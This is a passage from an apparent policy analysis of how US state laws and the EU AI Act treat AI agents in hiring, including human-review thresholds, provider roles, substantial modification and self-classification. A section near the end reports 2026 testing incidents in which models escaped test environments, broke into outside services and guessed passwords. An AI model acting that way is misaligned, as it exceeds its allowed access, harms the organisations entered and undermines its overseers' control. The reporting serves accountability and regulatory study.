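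Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a negligible one, and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law excludes clerical uses and tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. It also excludes general chatbots, but only if their acceptable use policy prohibits use for consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends them for that purpose.

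Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes this as a higher bar than the 2024 law's "substantial factor", which required only that a system assist a decision and be capable of altering it. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, complains that it is still much lower than California's bar. Both are right. An employer whose recruiter carefully weighs an agent's score against other evidence may fall outside California's rules, but is probably still covered in Colorado if the score made a difference.

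The attorney general must adopt rules on notices and consumer rights before the law takes effect, and may also clarify what material influence means. Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), from August, offered two standards:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A factor is negligible if | its effect on the outcome is trifling, trivial or incidental | it is not a substantial factor |
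| If other factors mattered more | this alone does not make the output negligible | the output may be negligible if they mattered significantly more |
| Evidence that helps the employer | the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, or never saw it | the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that supports the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide |

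The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). Standard 1 seems closer to the statute. If an agent's score accounts for a fifth of a hiring decision and interviews account for the rest, few people would call the score negligible, but under Standard 2 an employer could argue that it is negligible.

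Both standards presume that an output materially influenced a decision when the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviews it or receives data screened by it, and the decision is consistent with it. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption applies even when a reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the software.

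The statistical point is correct. If a recruiter and an agent each make the right yes-or-no choice 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases without influencing each other. But the presumption only requires the employer to produce evidence that it has, while an applicant has no way to learn whether the recruiter opened the CV. The draft is weaker in the evidence it accepts. Standard 2 lets an employer point to other information that supports the outcome, and most CVs contain something that would support a rejection.

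Colorado also uses human review as a remedy. After an adverse outcome, a person can ask for "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Providing this review doesn't exempt the employer from the law, since the right to it arises only because the law already covers the decision.

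The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also requires a notice of an adverse outcome to describe the part human reviewers played. In one example, an employer gives an automated score the same weight as interviewers' scores. The draft requires that employer to explain the score to the rejected candidate. New York's rule would not cover the employer, because the software's score doesn't outweigh the others.

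EPIC, a privacy organisation, testified at the 26 October hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility. Businesses want narrower rules and a later deadline. According to Crenshaw, the department has kept the January date but said that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Colorado's statute is settled, but its rules on what counts as material influence were still a draft as of the October hearing.

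### Do human reviewers make enough difference?

The argument for thresholds based on human involvement is partly about cost, as California's estimates show. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* warns that broad definitions cover ordinary business activity the legislature did not mean to regulate. A small employer that uses software to sort CVs by order of arrival shouldn't need a bias audit. A threshold can also encourage better practice. Employers have a reason to pay recruiters to read the CVs if doing so exempts them from some duties, and some won't pay for this if their duties are the same either way.

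Human review works as a safeguard only if reviewers change bad outcomes. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured applicants of one race. Participants who had no AI, or who received recommendations that favoured no race, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. Those who received biased recommendations chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. Some were still influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

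The participants were not professional recruiters making real appointments, so the 90% may not apply to workplace decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment with 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. These professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their own biases also affected their choices, even when the AI was fair.

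Better software may make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 CVs with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse AI. A provider that improves its agent could therefore weaken the human check its legal argument depends on.

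However, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found no sign that people deferred more to an algorithm than to the same advice from a human expert. It reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so the participants may have been unusually wary of algorithms. The finding also doesn't rule out deference to algorithms, because people defer to human experts too.

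Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The low rate doesn't by itself prove that clerks deferred to the software, since it might usually have been right, but the study also found that they lacked time and worried about having to justify a change to their supervisors.

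Like the nurses whose patients triggered no sepsis alert, even an attentive recruiter can't correct a mistake they never see. If an agent reduces 400 applications to a shortlist of 20, the recruiter may read all 20 carefully and still know nothing about the other 380. The recruiter finds out at the interview if the agent shortlisted a weak candidate, but not if it rejected a strong one. Colorado's draft presumption addresses this by including outputs that screen what the decision-maker sees. A reviewer's involvement should count separately for each person affected, because reading 20 applications carefully doesn't help the 380 applicants the agent rejected.

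Though they don't show that human review is useless, these studies suggest that a law should require evidence of what the reviewer did, and California's requirement that the reviewer analyse other relevant information is a better threshold than mere authority to decide.

### What an approval prompt approves

Many agents pause and ask a person for permission. Providers often describe this as keeping a human in the loop, but the person may be approving very different things. For the recruitment agent with 400 applicants, approval might cover

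- **the goal**, when a recruiter tells the agent to find the five best applicants and reject the rest;
- **the plan**, when the recruiter accepts the agent's proposal to score skills and experience and reject everyone below 60 points;
- **each action**, when the agent asks before it rejects or invites each applicant;
- **the final result**, when the recruiter receives five names and accepts them.

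The table shows whether each kind of approval could help take the agent outside the main duties of each law:

| Approval of | EU filter | New York | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the goal | no | no | no | no |
| the plan | no | no | no | rarely |
| each action | no | possibly | possibly | possibly |
| the final result | no | only for applicants the recruiter assesses | only for applicants the recruiter assesses | only for applicants the recruiter assesses |

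The EU column is the same throughout because the agent evaluates people. That is profiling, and no approval changes it.

Approving a goal or a plan fails in the American columns for another reason. At that stage the recruiter has no applicants' scores to review. Approving a plan still has some value, since the recruiter could notice that "no career gaps" would exclude many parents. Colorado might also treat a plan differently if a fixed rule decides the case. The department's first standard gives the example of a minimum grade average, and Crenshaw says the October draft accepts hard cut-offs that the employer applies consistently. A cut-off based on the agent's own score shouldn't qualify, because the agent would still determine who falls below it.

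Even when a person approves each action, much depends on the wording of the prompt. "Allow the agent to send an email?" is a request for technical permission, and the recruiter may click yes without noticing that the email rejects somebody. A better prompt is "Reject this applicant?", shown next to the CV, the score and the reasons for it. To meet California's test, the recruiter would still have to understand the score, analyse the rest of the application and be free to refuse. The same work would help the employer rebut the presumption in Colorado and support a claim in New York that the score did not outweigh everything else.

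The time a person spends on each decision is a useful check on such claims. Reading 400 applications for three minutes each takes 20 hours, while clicking through 400 prompts at four seconds each takes about 27 minutes. Most scaffolding can record when a prompt appeared and when the person answered, so the provider's log may show that nobody could have read the applications. An employer that plans to rely on human involvement should keep this log and record how often recruiters disagree with the agent.

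People also stop wanting to answer prompts. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention, but they were watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong instead of approving each step. That may be a sensible way to supervise code, which a programmer can test and correct. But it fits these hiring laws poorly, because a recruiter who supervises this way makes no individual judgement about the applicants whose rejections looked normal.

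An employer that really wants a person to decide can have the recruiter read the applications and record a decision before the agent does any work. The agent then checks the decision for contradictions, improves the wording of the letters and books the interviews. Colorado's first standard expressly treated a judgement recorded before the output as evidence of independence. In the EU, an agent sold only for this later work could meet the filter's conditions on procedural tasks or on improving completed human work, as long as it doesn't profile anyone. The employer would still save time on letters and scheduling, but it would have to pay for the 20 hours of reading.

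## Finding who is responsible and which exemptions apply

An agent can meet the definition of an AI system, do high-risk work and qualify for no exception, yet have nobody accept responsibility for it. Suppose a recruiter asks a general office agent to rank 60 applicants. The company that trained the underlying model supplies only the model. The agent's seller excludes hiring from its intended uses in all its materials. Volunteers wrote the software that connects the agent to the applicant database and released it for free. The employer thinks of itself as a customer who bought an office assistant. These descriptions may all be accurate, but the AI Act can still make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer may learn this only when an applicant complains.

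### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25(1) gives the provider's duties to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

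EU medical device law treats companies that rename, modify or repurpose a device much as the AI Act treats companies that do the same to a high-risk AI system. Rebranding is the simplest case, and the only one in which Article 25(1) of the AI Act expressly lets the companies divide the duties by contract.

Change of purpose matters most for agents. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general AI system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider because it has given the system a listed use, even though it has not altered the system technically.

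In Schnurr's next, harder case, a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff, and recruiters who still rank candidates themselves use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this changes the assistant's purpose, and warns that a low threshold for such a change would turn many ordinary users into providers. The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, but the concern is reasonable. A sensible test would be whether the organisation has adopted the use. One recruiter's request hardly changes what a product is for, but a written procedure for all recruiters to compare candidates with the assistant probably does.

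With agents, there may be no such choice. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to "clear my inbox", and the agent finds 60 job applications and rejects the 40 it considers weakest. Nobody decided to use the agent for hiring. Schnurr argues that the rule on change of purpose fits badly when a system's effective purpose comes from its own behaviour, and asks for guidance. The employer would still have duties under data protection and discrimination law. If the employer noticed the rejections and let the agent continue, it could no longer say that it hadn't chosen this use.

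### The duty to cooperate and its exception

Once somebody else takes over the role, Article 25(2) releases the original provider from responsibility for that particular system but requires it to cooperate closely with the new provider. In July 2026 the European Union amended the paragraph to spell out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
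- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The original provider has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The 2024 text already contained this exception, and the amendment makes explicit that it removes both the duty to cooperate and the duty to hand over documents.

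An agent's seller benefits in two ways from ruling out hiring as a use. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the agent stays out of the high-risk category if the seller excludes hiring consistently. Under Article 25(2), the seller also does not have to help a customer who uses the agent for hiring anyway. That customer has all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to meet them.

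The exception is defensible, because a seller that has told customers not to use its agent for hiring shouldn't have to open its systems to customers who use it that way anyway. An employer that wants help can buy a product made for hiring. But the exclusion should count only if it is genuine. If the seller's advertising contradicts it, the agent was high-risk from the start and the seller is still its provider.

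Lawmakers wrote that "this paragraph" does not apply to a seller that has excluded high-risk uses, but the same paragraph also releases the seller from the provider's role. Read literally, the text means that a seller that excluded hiring would remain the provider of its customer's hiring system. Lawmakers almost certainly didn't mean this, because the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documents.

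The customer could rely instead on Article 25(4), which requires written agreements with suppliers, including suppliers of AI systems, and makes no exception for suppliers that excluded high-risk uses. The seller would reply that this reading makes the exception in Article 25(2) pointless. The seller can also refuse to sign. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from these agreements, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

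### A retailer that builds its own agent

Suppose a retailer rents access to a general model and has its programmers connect the model to its email, calendar and applicant database. *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, from the German law blog Digitalisierung & Recht, points out that a company can become a provider without selling anything, simply by putting an agent into service under its own name for its own purposes. The retailer is then both provider and deployer.

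| What the retailer does | Its role |
|---|---|
| uses a finished recruitment agent as the maker intended | deployer of a high-risk system |
| builds an agent that summarises meetings | provider and deployer, without the high-risk duties |
| builds an agent that ranks applicants | provider and deployer of a high-risk system |
| sets a bought office agent to rank applicants, though its maker excluded hiring | the same, through change of purpose |

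A retailer has the same duties under both ways of ranking applicants, but different rights. If it builds on a bare model, it can't rely on Article 25(2), because it didn't take over an AI system that the model's maker had provided. It depends instead on a written agreement under Article 25(4) and on the documentation that makers of general-purpose models must give to businesses that build on them.

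| What the retailer needs | Where it can get it |
|---|---|
| how accurately and fairly the agent ranks its own applicants | its own tests |
| a record of every tool call | its own scaffolding |
| the model's capabilities and limitations | the model maker's documentation |
| details of the training data | a general public summary; more only by agreement |
| warning before the model changes | the contract |
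| access for deeper testing | the contract, or a model with published weights |

The most important evidence is how the agent ranks applicants for jobs in the retailer's own shops. The retailer can produce this evidence itself, and no model maker can know it in advance. The retailer depends most on the model maker for notice of changes. If the maker replaces the model, earlier tests no longer describe the agent in use, so the retailer should insist on a fixed model version or enough notice to repeat the tests. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more generally that agents widen the information gaps between model makers, system providers and deployers, and that duties based on disclosure don't close them.

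### Duties on the model itself

The maker of a general-purpose model has separate duties even if nobody builds a high-risk system on it. The maker must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The maker of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

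For an ordinary office agent, these duties cover some of the worst possible outcomes but few of the common problems. A model maker has to consider whether its model could help with large cyberattacks or escape human control, but it doesn't have to check whether the retailer's agent orders too much milk or sends customers the wrong invoice.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies signing the voluntary code for these models must define who in the company oversees systemic risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance. They must also give those people money, staff, information and computing power. This prevents a company's departments from blaming each other, but it can't prevent a model maker, an agent's seller and an employer from doing so.

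A business can become the provider of a model by modifying it, but only if the modification is very large. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties cover only its modification.

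Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the retailer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 100 million tokens from old applications, it uses about

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, about 40,000 times what the retailer used. Writing prompts and connecting tools involve no training, so they can never reach the threshold.

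The Commission's threshold is easy to apply and spares thousands of small businesses from duties meant for model makers. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a change adds to a model's risk. A little extra training can make a model much more likely to follow harmful requests, and connecting it to a payment account can make its mistakes far more expensive. The law leaves both changes to its rules for AI systems, which impose few duties unless the system is high-risk.

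### When a change restarts the assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but the term covers only changes that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment. Schnurr notes that this gives providers a strategic choice, since a broader first assessment costs more but leaves room for later changes.

Schnurr's example is a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The company then uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds analysis of candidates' videos. If nobody foresaw these changes, they are likely to amount to a substantial modification. Schnurr leaves several smaller changes open, and the most plausible answers seem to be these:

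| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| retraining on the last 12 months of applications | no, if planned and results stay within the assessed limits |
| lowering the shortlist cut-off in the maker's settings | no, if the maker assessed that range |
| using the system for all jobs, including managers | probably, if the assessment covered only entry-level jobs |
| replacing the underlying model | yes, if this was unforeseen and affects compliance |

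When a system continues to learn after release, the Act does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. This helps a provider that can state limits, such as a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants, but not one that writes "the agent will improve with experience".

The law firm Bristows summarises three ways in which Nannini and colleagues say an agent can change. The first is foreseen adaptation, such as choosing from a closed list of tools. The second is continued learning, in which the agent updates its model on data from use. The third is drift, in which the agent finds new ways to combine tools, builds up memories that change how it works or discovers strategies that happen to avoid oversight. Continued learning may restart the assessment, and drift is the hardest to judge because nobody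 planned it.

If a recruitment agent starts preferring candidates from one university, the cause might be a planned update, retraining on recent hires or a note in its memory that a manager once praised a graduate of that university. These can look the same from the outside. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This is convincing, because the provider can't show that the system it assessed is the one now running. But it doesn't rule out high-risk agents in general. A provider can clear the memory between vacancies, keep the model version fixed and record changes to tools and permissions, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful.

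Drift can also be hard to detect statistically. Suppose an agent shortlisted 20% of female applicants when its provider assessed it, and 200 women apply each month. The monthly rate could vary by chance between about 14% and 26%, so a fall to 17% would be easy to miss. Over a year, with 2,400 women, the range narrows to about 18% to 22%, and a sustained fall to 17% would be detectable. By then the agent would have rejected about 70 more women than the original version would have.

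In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) asks when an updated system is still the same system. The example is a hospital triage tool that sorts patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the tool every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the tool is the same, but many clinicians disagree.

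Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if it keeps the same function, has to meet the same requirements for working properly, and meets them equally well. On this view, the triage tool probably became a new system despite its stable accuracy, unless the provider had planned the changes. The proposal is useful because it draws attention to fairness and explanations as well as accuracy. Taken literally, it is too strict, since even an improvement in performance would create a new system. Under the Act, an unforeseen change matters only if it affects compliance or purpose. The hospital engineers' work might also make the hospital the provider, though it would be hard to separate its effect from that of the nightly updates.

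Ferrario also argues that the Act has no clear test for when two copies count as the same system. This matters more for agents, because each customer's copy may have different tools, prompts and memories. If a vendor supplies a recruitment agent to twelve employers, the vendor's test results may not be accurate for any of the twelve copies after a few months.

A vendor will want to call all its customers' agents one model, which could be worth a lot of money. Under the July 2026 amendment, the grace period for high-risk systems already on sale when the rules start also covers new units of the same "type and model". But the vendor would then be in a weak position if it told an authority that a fault in one customer's agent has nothing to do with the others.

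Changing one AI system can also affect another that nobody has modified. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI tool to score patients' risk before surgery and a second tool that uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first tool's maker recalibrates it under a plan approved in advance, and its accuracy improves. But the alarm tool now receives scores on a slightly different scale and may miss patients. The two tools together have become less safe, though neither maker has clearly made a substantial modification. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and these could address such cases.

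### Devices that hospitals make for themselves

Medical device law treats organisations that build for their own use more leniently. Under Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation, an EU hospital may make a device and use it on its own patients without a CE mark or a notified body. The device must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital must

- not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale;
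- justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs as well;
- make and use the device under an appropriate quality management system;
- publish a declaration that identifies the device and explains any safety requirement it does not fully meet;
- document the design, review experience from clinical use and correct problems;
- give the authority information about the device on request.

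A hospital whose IT department connects a certified dose calculator to a general agent could use this exemption only if it realised that it had made a medical device. It would also need the justification, the quality system and the declaration, none of which exists if someone made the connection in an afternoon. The exemption is unavailable if another company sells a certified dosing agent that works equally well. It is also unclear whether a hospital makes a device "only within" its walls if the model runs on another company's servers.

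The exemption also seems to affect whether a device is high-risk under the AI Act. A device that properly qualifies for it under Article 5(5) needs no third-party assessment, so it isn't high-risk on the product route. A dosing agent that a hospital builds for its own wards could therefore avoid the high-risk duties. An agent that ranks emergency patients would still have those duties, because Annex III lists emergency triage.

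The AI Act has no similar exemption for the retailer that builds its own recruitment agent. That seems right, because an employer loses little when its agent wrongly rejects someone it never meets, whereas a hospital has professional duties to its patients and bears many of the consequences if they come to harm. But the conditions on hospitals would suit many in-house agents outside the high-risk category, where the retailer currently doesn't even have to write down what its agent is for.

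### Personal use and open-source release

Digitalisierung & Recht applies the exemption for personal use to xAI's Grok Bot, an agent that has made phone calls for users in the United States since November 2026. The terms make the user solely responsible for the calls. In the EU, a private user would not be a deployer, and the provider could not use its terms to transfer its duties under the Act to that user. The exemption would not cover someone who used the agent to make calls for a club.

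The exemption mentions only deployers, so it doesn't clearly protect private users who become providers. If a family asks a general agent to rank applicants for a nanny job, the family has arguably changed the agent's purpose to recruitment. Article 25(1) applies to any "other third-party", so on a literal reading the parents could become providers of a high-risk system and have to write technical documentation, although no sensible authority would pursue them.

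The Act exempts a free and open-source AI system unless somebody releases it or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or it comes under the Act's bans or transparency rules. An agent that talks to people comes under the transparency rules, so publishing its code doesn't exempt it. Makers of open-source models are excused from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, but all makers still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

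A free recruitment agent comes closest to having no provider. Suppose a volunteer publishes one and an employer downloads it and uses it exactly as described. The employer did not develop the agent or change its purpose, so it can argue that it is only a deployer. The volunteer wasn't acting commercially and can argue that publishing code on a website does not place a product on the market. An authority might reply that the volunteer supplied the agent for its first use, which would give the volunteer the same duties as a software company. The employer would do better to accept the provider's role, particularly if it has added its own prompts and tools.

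### Research and testing before release

The Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A separate exemption, in Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. This exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which providers of high-risk systems may carry out under rules that include safeguards.

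Companies test unreleased models in ways that are neither clearly laboratory tests nor clearly releases. Schnurr describes public websites where people compare anonymous models, trials that send some users' requests to a new version, and private previews for selected customers. If all of these counted as releases, companies would face the full duties every time they wanted feedback, but if none did, a company could call a product a "preview" for years. According to Schnurr, there seems to be no regulated way to test general-purpose models outside the laboratory.

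In 2026 the exemption became important for another reason, when agents under test reached systems that belonged to other organisations:

| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | in May, models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software |
| OpenAI | in an incident disclosed in July, models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets |
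| Anthropic | a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations |
| Google | a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing passwords |

Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Gemini model treated the passwords as within the scope of its test. These agents were clearly AI systems in the ordinary sense, since they worked out their own steps and affected real computers. It is less clear that they had a provider in the Act's sense, because a provider is someone who puts a product on the market or into service.

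The companies have a good textual argument. The Act is product legislation, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that the Act still ties its scope to placing on the market and putting into service. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission either. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to leave the laboratory. The companies can also argue that a rule punishing them for finding dangerous abilities in tests might lead them to look less hard before release.

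The Commission interprets the duties for models with systemic risk more broadly. It told Soares that they apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. On this view, a company that sells a model must have managed the risks of developing it, and a break-in during testing is evidence that it did not. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on the RubyGems incident, which suggests that it considers at least some testing accidents reportable. The usual reason for not regulating laboratories is also weaker here, because the organisations that the agents entered had not agreed to take part in research.

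The Commission's argument is strongest if the model under test was already on sale in the EU or went on sale there later. It is weak for a model that is never released, which gives companies an incentive to avoid scrutiny by shelving a model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can also say they have shut down one model and are using another. Pandit thinks regulators should clarify which precautions they can demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem.

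The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments they can't break out of. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

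Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could follow in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported two days later that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the research exemption. If the Commission adopts that argument and finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The company could then ask the EU courts to decide how far the exemption reaches.

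## Checking a provider's own classification

When an employer buys a recruitment agent, usually only the provider has decided whether it is high-risk. In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, the lawyer Wesley Horion calls this a deliberate regulatory choice and not a loophole, since it spares companies an independent assessment just to find out which rules apply to them. That is a fair defence, because most AI systems are fairly harmless. But a provider saves a lot of money by concluding that its agent isn't high-risk, so customers, job applicants and authorities need some way to test that conclusion.

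### What the provider has to write down

Article 6(4) requires a provider to document its assessment only if it accepts that its system is one "referred to in Annex III" and then claims the exception in Article 6(3). A company that sells an interview scheduler to recruiters and relies on that exception has to record why it applies. Article 6(4) requires no record from a company that sells a general office agent and says hiring was never its purpose, because by the company's own account the agent isn't in Annex III. For agents, this second claim is probably more common.

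The Act doesn't prescribe a form for the assessment, so a provider might write only a paragraph. A useful assessment would give an outsider enough detail to repeat the reasoning. For the interview scheduler, the provider would identify the version, list what the tool reads and does, name the condition claimed, and explain why the tool does not profile anyone. The provider could also include a test, such as one showing that swapping two candidates' scores does not change the slots they are offered.

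### What the public register shows

The Commission wanted to abolish registration for systems that use the filter. Parliament and the Council kept it with simpler content, as A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) recounts. In the final regulation the European Union called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but it also deleted two of the nine items in each entry. One was a short summary of the provider's grounds, and the other was the list of member states where the system is available. An entry now contains

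- contact details for the provider and anyone acting for it;
- the system's trade name and an identifying reference;
- its intended purpose;
- the condition or conditions of the filter that the provider relies on;
- its status, such as on the market or recalled.

The entry for the interview scheduler could therefore amount to "books interviews, narrow procedural task, on the market". A reader learns which argument the provider chose but not why it should hold. Deleting the summary saved providers very little work, since they must write the full assessment anyway. A better reason to delete it is that lawyers would soon have copied stock phrases from one product to the next. Without the list of countries, somebody in Portugal can't tell from the register whether the product is on sale there.

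Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section and, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act, omit even the condition the provider claims. The register will also be of little use before December 2027, when the classification rules for listed uses start to apply. Even then, an agent's absence from it won't prove a breach, because the provider may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its agent isn't in Annex III. A missing bias audit didn't prove a breach in New York either.

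### Which documents to ask for

| Document | Who can get it | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| terms, manual, sales pages and videos, including old versions | mostly anyone | the stated purpose and when it changed |
| register entry | anyone, with the exceptions above | the condition claimed |
| Article 6(4) assessment | an authority; a customer if the contract provides for it | the provider's reasoning |
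| tools, permissions and standing prompts, with their authors | a customer in part; an authority | what the agent can do and who set it up |
| test reports | an authority; a customer if the contract provides for it | which tasks the provider expected |
| logs | the provider or customer; an authority | what people used the agent for |

A customer can best ask before signing, when the provider still wants the sale. A job applicant has no contract with the provider, so must start with the employer. Data protection law lets the applicant request the personal data the employer holds about them, which may include a score or ranking the employer never mentioned.

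### What authorities can demand and order

Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which checks that products on sale comply with the law. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. Authorities must also protect trade secrets, so the complainant may never see the provider's assessment.

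If the provider relied on the filter, the authority uses Article 80:

1. It needs "sufficient reason" to think that the system is high-risk. A good complaint supplies this, for instance by attaching the register entry and a sales video that contradicts it.
2. It evaluates the classification against Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
3. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and sets a deadline for corrective action.
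4. If the provider doesn't act, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it.
5. Other member states and the Commission have three months to object to that measure. If none does, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must take appropriate measures too.

An authority can reclassify a system without proving bad faith. Article 80 provides for one fine if the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements, and another if it doesn't comply by the deadline. A provider that made an honest mistake and fixes it in time avoids both, although an authority might still penalise the earlier breach of the high-risk duties. The usual maximum for those breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies.

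Article 80 is poorly suited to cases where the provider of a general agent never invoked the filter. The authority can then use Article 79, which covers AI systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and order corrections within at most 15 working days. But it must first find such a risk. To impose the high-risk duties, it must also show that the agent's intended purpose included a listed use, and it has no Article 6(4) document to start from.

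Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone's rights were infringed, these bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests. These powers concern high-risk systems in Annex III, so a provider could object that its exempted agent isn't high-risk. It would therefore help for an equality body to request reclassification of the agent at the same time.

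With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence over an AI system when the same company or group makes both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The AI Office would normally supervise a large model developer's own agent for office work, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's agent built on the same model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate this division and that this could slow intervention.

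The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to give access to a system and explain it, and make the company preserve data. The last power is especially useful for agents, whose logs may disappear within weeks. If a company ignores a binding request for information, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with yearly sales of €365 million, that is up to €50,000 a day.

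### How reliable is self-classification?

The best-known figures date from 2023, when appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, published *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. appliedAI classified 106 AI systems that companies used in functions such as personnel and production, working from the drafts that the EU institutions were then negotiating.

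| Classification | Share of the 106 systems |
|---|---|
| high-risk | 18% |
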